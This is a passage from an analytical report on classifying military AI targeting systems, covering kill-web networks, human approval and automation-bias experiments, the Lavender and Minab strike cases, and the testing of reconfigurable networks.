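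Naming the system is still not enough to tell decision support from autonomy. Wood and colleagues deliberately say little about particular deployments, and they acknowledge that one can rarely judge from a system alone whether its use is permissible. One of their categories, "last mile targeting", is an example. If an operator picks out a tank, jamming cuts her link to the drone, and the drone completes the attack, the directive treats this as semi-autonomous because she selected the target. If the tank drives into woodland and the drone attacks another tank that looks like it, the drone has selected the target. A useful description would therefore have to include what the software may do after the link is lost.

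### Where the criteria agree

Applied to the three hard cases, the criteria give these results.

| Criterion | Landmine | List with one entry | Ten-second veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Outside its scope | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Red Cross definition | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| CCW paragraph 25 | Disputable | Probably outside | Probably inside |
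| Path to harm | Direct | Through a person | Direct |
| Ten-level scale, for decisions | 10 | 4 or 5 | 6 |

The criteria classify the mine differently mostly because they differ in scope. The CCW entry is disputable because a pressure fuse hardly "identifies" anything, and China's remarks suggest that it would exclude such weapons. The classification matters less because the convention already has separate rules on mines.

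The criteria agree on the other two cases because each in effect depends on what happens if the officer does nothing. No attack follows from the one-entry list, whereas the attack goes ahead under the veto window. On the ten-level scale, the boundary is between levels 5 and 6, which is also the boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. A state that wanted to call its veto window decision support would have to argue that an officer who stays silent for ten seconds has determined the target, and none of the definitions gives that argument much support.

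This test is clear, and engineers can run it by leaving the console unattended. But it identifies who has to act and is a poor measure of how much anyone thinks. Suppose the program with the veto window announces a new target every two seconds. Five countdowns are then running at any moment, and the officer has two seconds for each target if she never looks away. At that rate, a ten-hour window would give her no more time per target. If the program announced only one target a day, a ten-hour window would allow a thorough review, but the system would still be autonomous under the directive.

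Meanwhile, an officer who approves a one-entry list every two seconds is using decision support by every criterion in the table. Blanchard and Bruun's warning about passive approval applies to her, but it depends on how she behaves, which no definition based on the equipment can capture. Comparing the two officers would require knowing how many alternatives each could see, how long each had for each target, what evidence was on the screen and how often each refused approval.

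## Classifying a component and classifying the whole network

A targeting network divides its work among many programs and machines, and its owner can truthfully say that none of them is an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth calling Maven a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker". That may be true of Maven and of every other program in a network, but the network could still find and destroy a vehicle without anyone having decided to attack that vehicle.

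### The argument from the parts

Imagine a network that hunts mobile rocket launchers. A drone films the roads, a recognition program labels the vehicles, and an assignment program ranks them and matches them with weapons. A control program then sends orders to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they dive on a target. The case for calling all this decision support runs as follows:

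1. Each component only describes, recommends, relays or executes.
2. An autonomous weapon both selects a target and attacks it.
3. No component does both, so no component is an autonomous weapon.
4. Therefore the network is not an autonomous weapon.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the third. Some properties that all the parts of a machine share, such as being made of steel, also belong to the machine. Weighing less than a kilogram need not, since a hundred such parts can make a machine of fifty kilograms. Selecting and attacking is more like weight, because one component can select and another can attack. Here the assignment program selects, the munition attacks and the control program connects them. If no person makes a decision in between, the whole network selects and attacks without human intervention. Armed forces can hardly object to this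 reasoning, since they join systems together to gain abilities that none of the systems has alone.

The first premise is also weaker than it seems, because whether a program's output is a recommendation depends on what receives it. Suppose the assignment program produces the line "vehicle 7, munition 3". This is a recommendation if it appears on the screen of an officer who can ignore it, but an order if it goes straight to the control program. A programmer could not tell which it was by inspecting only the assignment program.

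The parts of an autonomous network are not necessarily autonomous weapons themselves, and the recognition program is not a weapon at all. Export rules that covered only autonomous weapons might therefore let a supplier sell every component separately.

People can be components too. If the weapon were a crewed gun, soldiers would load and fire it, but a crew that receives only coordinates cannot tell a launcher from a farm truck. If the crew's work counted as human intervention, as a literal reading could allow, a state could keep almost any network outside the definitions by leaving one uninformed soldier at the end of it. It makes more sense to ask whether a person made a decision about the target.

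The CCW characterisation covers weapons together with other components, so it gives little support for limiting it to single devices. The ICRC (2026) called it the foundation for all the provisions that follow and warned against reducing its scope. If "weapon" meant only the munition, those provisions might not apply to a network that selects targets outside the munition.

### The case for classifying weapons one at a time

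A procurement office can test a munition on a range and a lawyer can assess the results, but no office buys a kill web as a single product. Several services own its parts, and the links between them may change during a battle. These are serious practical obstacles to reviewing a network, but States could review the connections as well as the weapons. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, States should conduct legal reviews when they develop, acquire or adopt LAWS, and should review modifications that significantly affect how existing ones identify, select and engage targets. Connecting an assignment program directly to a munition could count as adopting such a system, even if each had passed its own tests.

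A network also has no obvious boundary. It relies on satellites, data centres and power stations, and if all of those count as part of the weapon, the term "weapon" becomes useless. One way to draw the boundary is to trace the target information back from an attack to the last human decision that fixed the target, and to classify only the components that processed or carried the information after that decision. This excludes power stations because they never handle the information.

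A boundary drawn this way applies to individual paths through the network, which can fall into different categories. The earlier toy network of 3 sensors, 2 command posts and 4 weapons had 24 paths. If an officer approves attacks at one command post and the other post forwards them automatically, 12 paths include a human decision and 12 do not, so no single label fits the whole network.

Routing software could make the problem worse. If the officer takes 30 seconds and the automatic post takes one, a program that picks the fastest path will nearly always avoid the officer. The network would then operate almost entirely autonomously, even though a person controls one of its two command posts. To prevent this, the armed force would have to require human approval on every path, because a rule for one command post would still let the software use the other.

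### Targeting as a distributed human process

The remaining objection is that people constrain a network throughout by setting its objectives, areas and rules of engagement. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes how much human work this involves. She attended military targeting courses and exercises and talked to more than fifty practitioners.

NATO doctrine divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Before the first phase, the allied governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or ballistic missiles. The commander gives final approval to the target list in the fourth phase, and the kill chain takes up only part of the fifth.

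Target development alone contains several checks. Staff study how the enemy's forces depend on one another, verify the intelligence on each target, and check whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's objectives. A board that typically includes legal and political advisers discusses the proposed targets, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends them. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that an armed force following similar steps could in many situations lawfully use weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input, provided people decide when and how to use them.

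Roorda's conclusion is about lawfulness, and a weapon can be both lawful and autonomous. Objectives and rules limit what a network may attack, but if no person selects the individual vehicle, the software must. Under the GGE's December draft, too, a system does not fall outside the characterisation merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

Ekelhof's account also weakens the case for looking only at weapons. If people select targets over several phases, software with no connection to a weapon can influence the choice in any phase. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told her that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. A filter that discards a report limits what the analyst can nominate, which limits what the commander can approve. Ekelhof therefore wants the debate to focus on autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons. She cites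 research on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, as well as the aircraft.

Her account is less reassuring for these networks than for a planned air campaign, because it deals mainly with deliberate targeting. She leaves aside the special problems of dynamic targeting, which compresses the same steps. She also excludes self-defence systems such as the Patriot, because no elaborate targeting process precedes their use. Kill webs are attractive largely because they can deal with targets that appear too late to plan for, and a board of advisers is least likely to meet in those cases.

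### Distributed agency

Bode (2025) goes further than Ekelhof in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. She argues that when people work with AI, agency (the capacity to make choices and act) is distributed between them and the technology. It arises from their interaction, so studying the person and the program separately is not enough to understand it.

Suppose an officer sees a list of 12 detections and picks one of three launchers. On Ekelhof's account, an earlier link in the chain limited her options, and a better process might restore them. On Bode's, the display may also have shaped her choice among those options by affecting what she thought was important and how quickly she thought she had to act. Bode is therefore sceptical of plans that divide tasks between people and machines as if each had fixed strengths. A person who hands a task to a machine becomes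 its supervisor, and people are often bad at staying vigilant.

Networks multiply these interactions because one soldier may control several platforms that exchange data with one another and with decision support programs. A program's role can also depend on its surroundings. Nadibaidze gives the example of Gospel and Lavender, which Israel may have intended as databases for intelligence analysts. Israeli forces appear to have used them to validate targets, often in combination with other systems. A classification based on each program's intended function would not have reflected this change.

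Distributed agency is useful for describing influence, but it does not separate autonomous weapons from other systems. Bode places human-machine practices on a spectrum from more human to more machine agency, and even an officer reading a map marked by someone else would presumably fall somewhere on it. She proposes that armed forces map their practices and then judge which are acceptable, perhaps allowing machines more room in data processing than in target nomination. She does not claim that the spectrum identifies autonomous weapons, and a yes-or-no classification still requires finding out who fixed the target.

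### One network in five arrangements

The launcher-hunting network can operate in at least five ways without any change to its drone or its munitions.

| Arrangement | Who fixes the specific target | When | With what information | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) An algorithm proposes the architecture in peacetime | Nobody yet | No target exists | Estimated cost and performance of the units | Decision support for planners |
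| (b) A commander picks from ranked kill webs | The commander | Before or when she picks one | Data on the target, and each web's odds and timing | Decision support, if the web attacks only that target |
| (c) An operator approves each attack | The operator | Shortly before the attack | The image, the label, a map and the proposed weapon | Decision support; semi-autonomous under the US directive |
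| (d) A commander approves an area and a time, and the network chooses targets and weapons | The software, within limits people set | After activation, perhaps hours later | Live sensor data compared with a target profile | Autonomous |
| (e) As in (c), but the link fails and the weapon continues to search | The operator at first, then the weapon if it may switch targets | Before and after the link fails | An ageing image, then the weapon's own camera | Depends on what the weapon may attack |

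The classification of (a) covers only the planning, and the same architecture could later operate in any of the other four ways. The classification of (b) depends on whether the commander's selection fixes the target. It does if she chooses a combination of units to destroy one launcher she has seen. But if she chooses a combination to "protect the bridge until six o'clock", the software has to find the targets, and the arrangement is really (d).

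The programs in (c) and (d) can be identical except for one condition. In (c), the control program sends an order when it receives the operator's approval. In (d), it sends the order when the vehicle is inside the approved area, the time has not run out and the recognition score exceeds a threshold. If the assignment program makes ten proposals in an hour and one of them concerns a farm truck, an operator in (c) who notices the mistake will approve nine. In (d), the network attacks all ten vehicles, although the recognition and ranking software has produced the same output. The Patriot's manual and automatic modes show that this design is realistic. An inspector would therefore need to see the settings and the log of approvals as well as the list of software.

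*Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, separates the two much as the Red Cross definition does, by whether an operator decides on a specific target, place and time. The commander in (d) has decided on the place and time only roughly, and has not decided on a specific vehicle.

However, the label "autonomous" covers very different degrees of risk. Assume that, for every 100 square kilometres, the network meets one civilian vehicle an hour that it would mistake for a launcher. If the commander approves 200 square kilometres for six hours, it will meet 12 on average. If she approves 2 square kilometres for three minutes, the average is 0.001. Both are arrangement (d), although if the area is small enough and surrounds a convoy she has just identified, the convoy's vehicles might count as a specific group, which would put the attack outside the CCW characterisation.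 The December draft calls for limits on area, duration and the number of engagements, which address this difference in risk.

In (e), the operator's decision specifies the target's location less precisely as time passes. She approves an attack on a launcher at 14.00, the link fails a minute later, and the munition arrives at 14.05. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could by then be five kilometres away. In open desert, that leaves a circle of about 79 square kilometres to search, which may contain other launchers and trucks. The classification then depends on whether the munition is allowed to attack only the approved vehicle or anything that matches a launcher's profile. In the second case, the operator has in effect approved a type of target, and the weapon selects which vehicle to attack.

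Someone has to choose before the flight between these rules and alternatives such as returning, crashing harmlessly or striking the last known position. If the munition may switch targets after losing the link, it has that capability even when the link holds, and reviewers who look only at normal operation would miss it. The December draft says states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. A change from "this launcher" to "any launcher" looks like such a modification. A state could reply that a person authorised the change in advance, so much depends on the wording of the original order.

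Bode cites several reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions have used force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. An operator may have picked out the target before that stage, so the reports do not necessarily describe weapons choosing their own targets. To classify those attacks, one would need to know what the munitions could do if they lost sight of the target.

### The incentive to let the weapon decide

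An essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, written when the US Navy was beginning to promote kill webs, argues that they encourage armed forces to adopt something like (e). A kill web separates the sensor from the weapon, so each attack depends on communications, which are slow when many sensors share them and which an enemy will try to jam. The side that acts faster has the advantage, so planners will see waiting for a human as the weak point. They will then have a reason to put the sensor and the weapon on one platform and authorise it to shoot.

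The author, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, sees a similar danger when communications work. If there is too much data for people to read, algorithms will tell them which targets are correct, and the human becomes "merely a waypoint" between sensor and weapon. This concerns (b) and (c), where a person formally decides, while the argument about lost communications is that a person no longer takes part in the decision.

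The premise about motives has some support. Blanchard and Bruun list reach, persistence and speed among the purposes of autonomous weapons, and give operation without a constant link as an example. As a rough calculation, if the link fails on 40 per cent of flights and the munition always aborts when it does, an armed force needs about 1.7 times as many munitions to complete the same number of attacks. A commander who is short of munitions will be tempted to let them continue without the link.

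The essay considers improving communications with "tactical clouds", which store and process data on ships or aircraft near the fighting so that people there stay involved. It argues that the enemy would attack these ships and aircraft, that adding more of them would worsen the communications problem, and that people would still have too much data to understand. It gives no figures for these claims, and whether adding more helps or hurts presumably depends on the design.

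A kill web can also route messages around a broken link, as Rainmaker did at Project Convergence. If each of four routes to the last relay had an even chance of surviving, at least one would survive 94 per cent of the time. That assumes the routes fail independently, which is optimistic if one jammer can block them all. Rerouting also doesn't help with the final link, from the relay to the munition. If that link works 60 per cent of the time, the operator can reach the munition about 56 per cent of the time, and even perfect routes to the relay would raise this only to 60 per cent.

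Ekelhof replies differently, arguing that people choose to lose human control when they introduce technology without considering the consequences, or after accepting them. An armed force can require its munitions to abort and pay for the extra ones, or keep a crewed aircraft nearby. This rebuts the claim that autonomy is inevitable, but the essay's argument depends only on the weaker claim that there is an incentive for it. Ekelhof herself expects that states might drop their self-imposed restrictions in a major war if their adversaries were willing to take greater risks.

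Some governments would not treat every delegation of this kind as a loss of control. Türkiye told the CCW expert group that its text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On that view, a munition that continues towards an approved launcher after losing its link could still be under human control. A munition that searches for other launchers within strict limits might be too, but it would still be selecting its own targets.

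The essay assumes that a weapon becomes autonomous when planners merge it with its sensor. An unsigned comment beneath the essay points out that a weapon can be effectively autonomous without putting "sensor, analyst and shooter into one AI-driven package". Arrangement (d) is an example, because its drone, software and munitions are separate and the links between them may work perfectly. Better communications would eliminate one reason to remove the operator, but they would also make it easier for the network to attack without her.

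## What human approval adds to a machine recommendation

An operator who must approve each attack can stop any of them, which is why officials present her approval as the main safeguard in a targeting network. How much her approval protects anyone depends on which proposals she refuses. Three ways of reviewing a list of 100 proposed attacks, 10 of them mistaken, illustrate this.

| Way of reviewing | Refusals | Attacks | Mistaken attacks | Share mistaken |
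| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Refuse ten at random | 10 | 90 | 9 on average | 10% |
| Refuse eight mistakes and two sound proposals | 10 | 90 | 2 | 2.2% |

An officer who approves every recommendation only passes on the machine's output. Refusing at random reduces the number of attacks, but each remaining attack is as likely to be mistaken as before. Human approval improves the selection of attacks only if the officer can tell mistaken recommendations from sound ones, and the number of refusals alone does not show whether she can.

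### What an officer needs in order to refuse

One condition is that reviewers have enough time. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that judgement becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. In the earlier hypothetical example, 20 reviewers sharing 1,000 recommendations an hour have 72 seconds for each.

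If a proper check took five minutes, the same 20 people could handle only 240 recommendations an hour, and handling 1,000 would require 84 reviewers. The 20 could instead spend 20 seconds on each of 900 routine cases, which would leave nine minutes for each of the other 100. That makes sense if someone can tell in advance which cases are routine, but the software that the reviewers are supposed to check would probably do the sorting.

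Extra time does little to help an officer who sees only the label "launcher" and a confidence score, because she cannot discover from them that the label is wrong. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, the "triage trap", in which the workflow narrows a commander's options before she knows there was a choice. This differs from ordinary automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one. The article attributes the trap less to the software than to institutions that value speed and apparent certainty over deliberation.

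The officer also has to be good at the task. If she cannot tell a launcher from a fuel tanker in a thermal image, she is guessing when she overrules the software, and following it might be safer.

Even a competent officer with formal authority to reject a machine's recommendation may have reasons to accept it. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, a commander who trusts her own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the software can say that she used the most advanced tool available.

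Finally, human approval adds something only if there is a real chance that the officer will refuse. If the software is wrong once in 100 proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that 300 in a row are all correct is about 5 per cent. An officer who has approved 300 in a row has therefore probably approved a mistake, unless the software is much more accurate than that.

### Experiments on automation bias

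*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a survey of 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds there was none.

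Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 19 per cent for the people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge encourages too much trust. But these figures count every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The study is good evidence of how familiarity with AI affects people's willingness to take its advice, but weak evidence about trained analysts in combat.

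In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to cover all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct, which should be about half. A regression limited to trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and other factors, predicts rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

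Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also did better in the practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent. The regression adjusts for this, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably misleading. The cadets did 1,180 easier trials. If 44 per cent of these had AI advice, as in the experiment as a whole, that would be about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so many of the supposed rejections may be cadets keeping an answer that was already correct.

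*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came much closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a decision support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information eliminated the gap. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

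Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Its participants and interface make it the most relevant of the three studies to combat. But a group that approves fewer of the software's proposals could still approve most of the wrong ones, because willingness to approve is different from the ability to spot mistakes.

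The experiments may understate automation bias in combat. In the aircraft task, participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box around a vehicle from the start. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. But officers may be more careful when lives are at stake, as the Israeli results suggest. None of the experiments reproduced weeks of fatigue or pressure from superiors to attack more targets.

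### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim that officers merely passed on a machine's output concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army did not require officers to check why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One officer reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. By this account, the army knew that about 10 per cent of the markings were errors.

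If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a person's sex would catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman, so this form of approval would add almost nothing.

Lack of staff would not fully explain such short checks. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 3,080 hours at five minutes each. Ten officers working ten hours a day could finish the longer checks in about a month. Longer checks were therefore feasible unless the army wanted to attack most of the list within days.

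The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a response to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage.

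Part of the disagreement is about the difference between rules and practice, because hurried officers can skip an examination that their directives require. Other parts are harder to reconcile. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, reports that Abraham's sources say Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, but notes that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify their accounts. A system that scores people for their resemblance to known militants is more than a database. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

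Later work has not settled the matter. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, consider the initial reporting that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. Abraham has repeated his claim. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he said that for many months the only supervision of the identification was checking the target's sex. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but this finding does not address how long officers took.

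*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the Israeli systems. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's testimony about their own routine, and no public data show how common it was. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would do much to resolve the dispute.

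### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Casualty figures vary. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, says that 123 children died and that a UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total at more than 150 people. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* gives about 120 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, mentions reports of totals from 150 to 175.

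The Pentagon has not released its internal inquiry, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls and entrances separated it from the military area by about 2017, and that satellite images from 2018 showed a football field. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

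Targeting staff reportedly relied on an image that was about seven years old and did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the football field, so the one they used may have been older.

Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true if staff relied on the software for a check it was never meant to perform. Zee News adds that Maven had helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

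There is good evidence that an American missile hit the school, and officials say staff used Maven heavily to prepare the strikes. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. It is also unclear whether software proposed the site or only displayed its database entry, who approved the attack, and what that person saw.

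More time alone might not have saved the school. An officer who spent an hour on the same database entry and old image would probably have confirmed that the site was military, but a recent image could have exposed the mistake within a minute. A building that had been in the database for years may also have looked like a routine case that a busy staff would review for 20 seconds.

If the officials are right, the staff made what researchers call an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation raised no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not test for such errors, because participants in their experiment could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' low rates of automation bias are therefore weak evidence about the kind of reliance that officials describe at Minab.

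### Would people do better without the software?

Defenders of these tools can reply that people without them also make mistakes, often with worse information. The Minab case partly supports this, since the targeting database was already out of date and a staff without Maven might have used the same entry. People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down, according to Kahn and colleagues. But trusting the machine can also be fatal. Established practice had favoured the Patriot's automated settings, and Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which its automated tracking and identification failed and three people died.

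These cases show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not which is more common. A fair comparison would give staff with and without the software the same targets, whose true identity the organisers know, and record both mistaken approvals and time taken. No public study seems to have done this for attacks near civilians. The Air Force's DASH experiments compared the quality of plans, and the figures from Maven exercises compare staffing. Shereshevsky considers it an open question whether a bitter urban war would be much less destructive without such software.

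Even if the software were more accurate than people, it could produce more mistakes because it proposes more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If 20 per cent of the people's proposals were wrong and only 5 per cent of the system's, the people would propose 20 mistaken targets in a year and the system more than 900.

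Shereshevsky is more concerned about the software's correct recommendations than its mistakes. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike everything. If software removes that limit, an officer may have to reject some lawful, correctly identified targets because attacking all of them would cause too much destruction. Shereshevsky says this argument rests on theory, not empirical findings. If he is right, teaching officers to spot the software's mistakes would address only part of the problem.

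### Measures that might improve approval

One measure against automation bias is to have the officer record her own judgement before she sees the software's. This takes more time, so a busy staff might reserve it for a random sample of cases and for attacks near civilians. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Romeo and Conti found that such measures work best when they make people examine the output critically and verify it independently. Romeo and Conti also warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

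In the Israeli experiments, more detail made participants as willing to approve proposals from the software as proposals from human officers. This is an improvement if the software's proposals are sound, but anyone who tests an explanation should also check whether it makes people approve more bad proposals.

Displays can also show how much to trust a result. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the civilian comparison group hardly responded to the difference. Trained users may therefore benefit from information about reliability. At Minab, a confidence score based on the old database entry could have been high but wrong, so the dates of the latest image and the last human check would have been more useful.

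After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. It is hard to judge how much they help without knowing how many anomalies they miss. Staff who expect a warning about every outdated entry may check even less when no warning appears.

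Armed forces could record each refusal, the officer's reasons, and what investigators later learned about the target. An officer who refused would then have evidence to defend her decision, which might weaken the career incentive to follow the software. Supervisors could also see whether a unit had stopped refusing altogether. But the record would not show how many mistaken recommendations officers approved unless investigators also examined the approvals.

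Supervisors can address this more directly by inserting proposals they know to be false into the queue and counting how many the officers catch. A technical block prevents any approved fake from reaching a weapon. If 50 of the 1,000 proposals in the earlier illustration were fakes, they would take up one of the 20 hours of staff time. Small tests give only a rough estimate, since an officer who catches 7 out of 10 fakes could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent.

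Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect that seeded errors would also keep people alert, but there seem to be no published results from real targeting staffs. The seeded errors would have to include errors of omission. For example, supervisors could insert a building with an outdated database entry and no warning, and see whether anyone asks for a recent image.

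## Testing a network whose composition changes

If algorithms keep redesigning or reassembling a targeting network, testers examine one arrangement and soldiers then fight with a different one. Suppose supervisors hide 50 false proposals in a queue and the officers catch 40. That result applies to the network the officers were using at the time. They might catch 45 of the next 50 if a new camera shows them more detail, or 25 if a new ranking program sends them harder cases. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues argue that testing machine decisions calls for new methods, whether the machine works alone or in a team with people.

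Approved parts can also behave differently in a new combination. Imagine a command post that nominates a vehicle as a target only if two drones independently report a launcher. Each drone mistakes a farm truck for a launcher one time in 20, so both make the mistake one time in 400. An engineer then adds a link that lets the second drone receive the first drone's labels and forward them as its own. A mistake by the first drone now produces two matching reports, so the rate of false nominations rises to one in 20. Both drones and the command post would still pass their own tests.

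In 2003, a US Patriot air defence system accidentally shot down a British Tornado. According to a policy paper from ARI, an American advocacy group, the US Army responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. A tactical director later ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, readying the launchers under the new safeguard allowed it to fire without a further order. This was the second Patriot attack on a friendly aircraft in that war.

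Nobody can test every combination of links in a large network. Ten optional links, each on or off, allow 2^10 = 1,024 configurations. At an hour per test, a team working around the clock would need about six weeks to test them all. Thirty optional links allow 2^30 configurations, or just over a billion, and the same team would need more than 120,000 years.

Sampling greatly reduces the number of configurations to test. For a network of 30 links, eight well-chosen configurations are enough to include every pair of links with both on, both off, and each on without the other. They could expose faults that depend on two links but might miss those that depend on three. Testers would also have to try each configuration in different weather, against different targets, and against an enemy who is trying to deceive the network.

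### A firefighting program outside its training conditions

A good test result may no longer hold when conditions change, even if the network's members stay the same. Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu (2026), in *Brittle by Design?*, trained a program to coordinate ten simulated firefighting aircraft, five of them seaplanes and five small electric aircraft that take off vertically. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions repeatedly and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The task is civilian, but the fleet is a system of systems in which the program gives each aircraft a tactic and the aircraft selects its own part of the fire.

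Every ten simulated minutes, the program receives data on the weather, the fire and the aircraft, and assigns each aircraft one of 17 tactics. With ten aircraft, there are about two trillion possible assignments. The score starts at 1, falls as burnt area, cost, emissions and deaths increase, and drops by a further 1 if the fire escapes from the region.

Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one program on a replica of the Palisades in California, where a real fire broke out in January 2025, another on a hypothetical town in the Pyrenees, and a third on both places. Each program trained on 150,000 simulated fires. They compared the programs with two baselines, one that assigned tactics at random and one that followed a fixed rule, sending the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect urban areas. They tested all five on the same 1,000 fires in each of the two places,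 and on another 1,000 fires on the Aegean island of Salamis, which they had not used in training.

| Mean score | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on the Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

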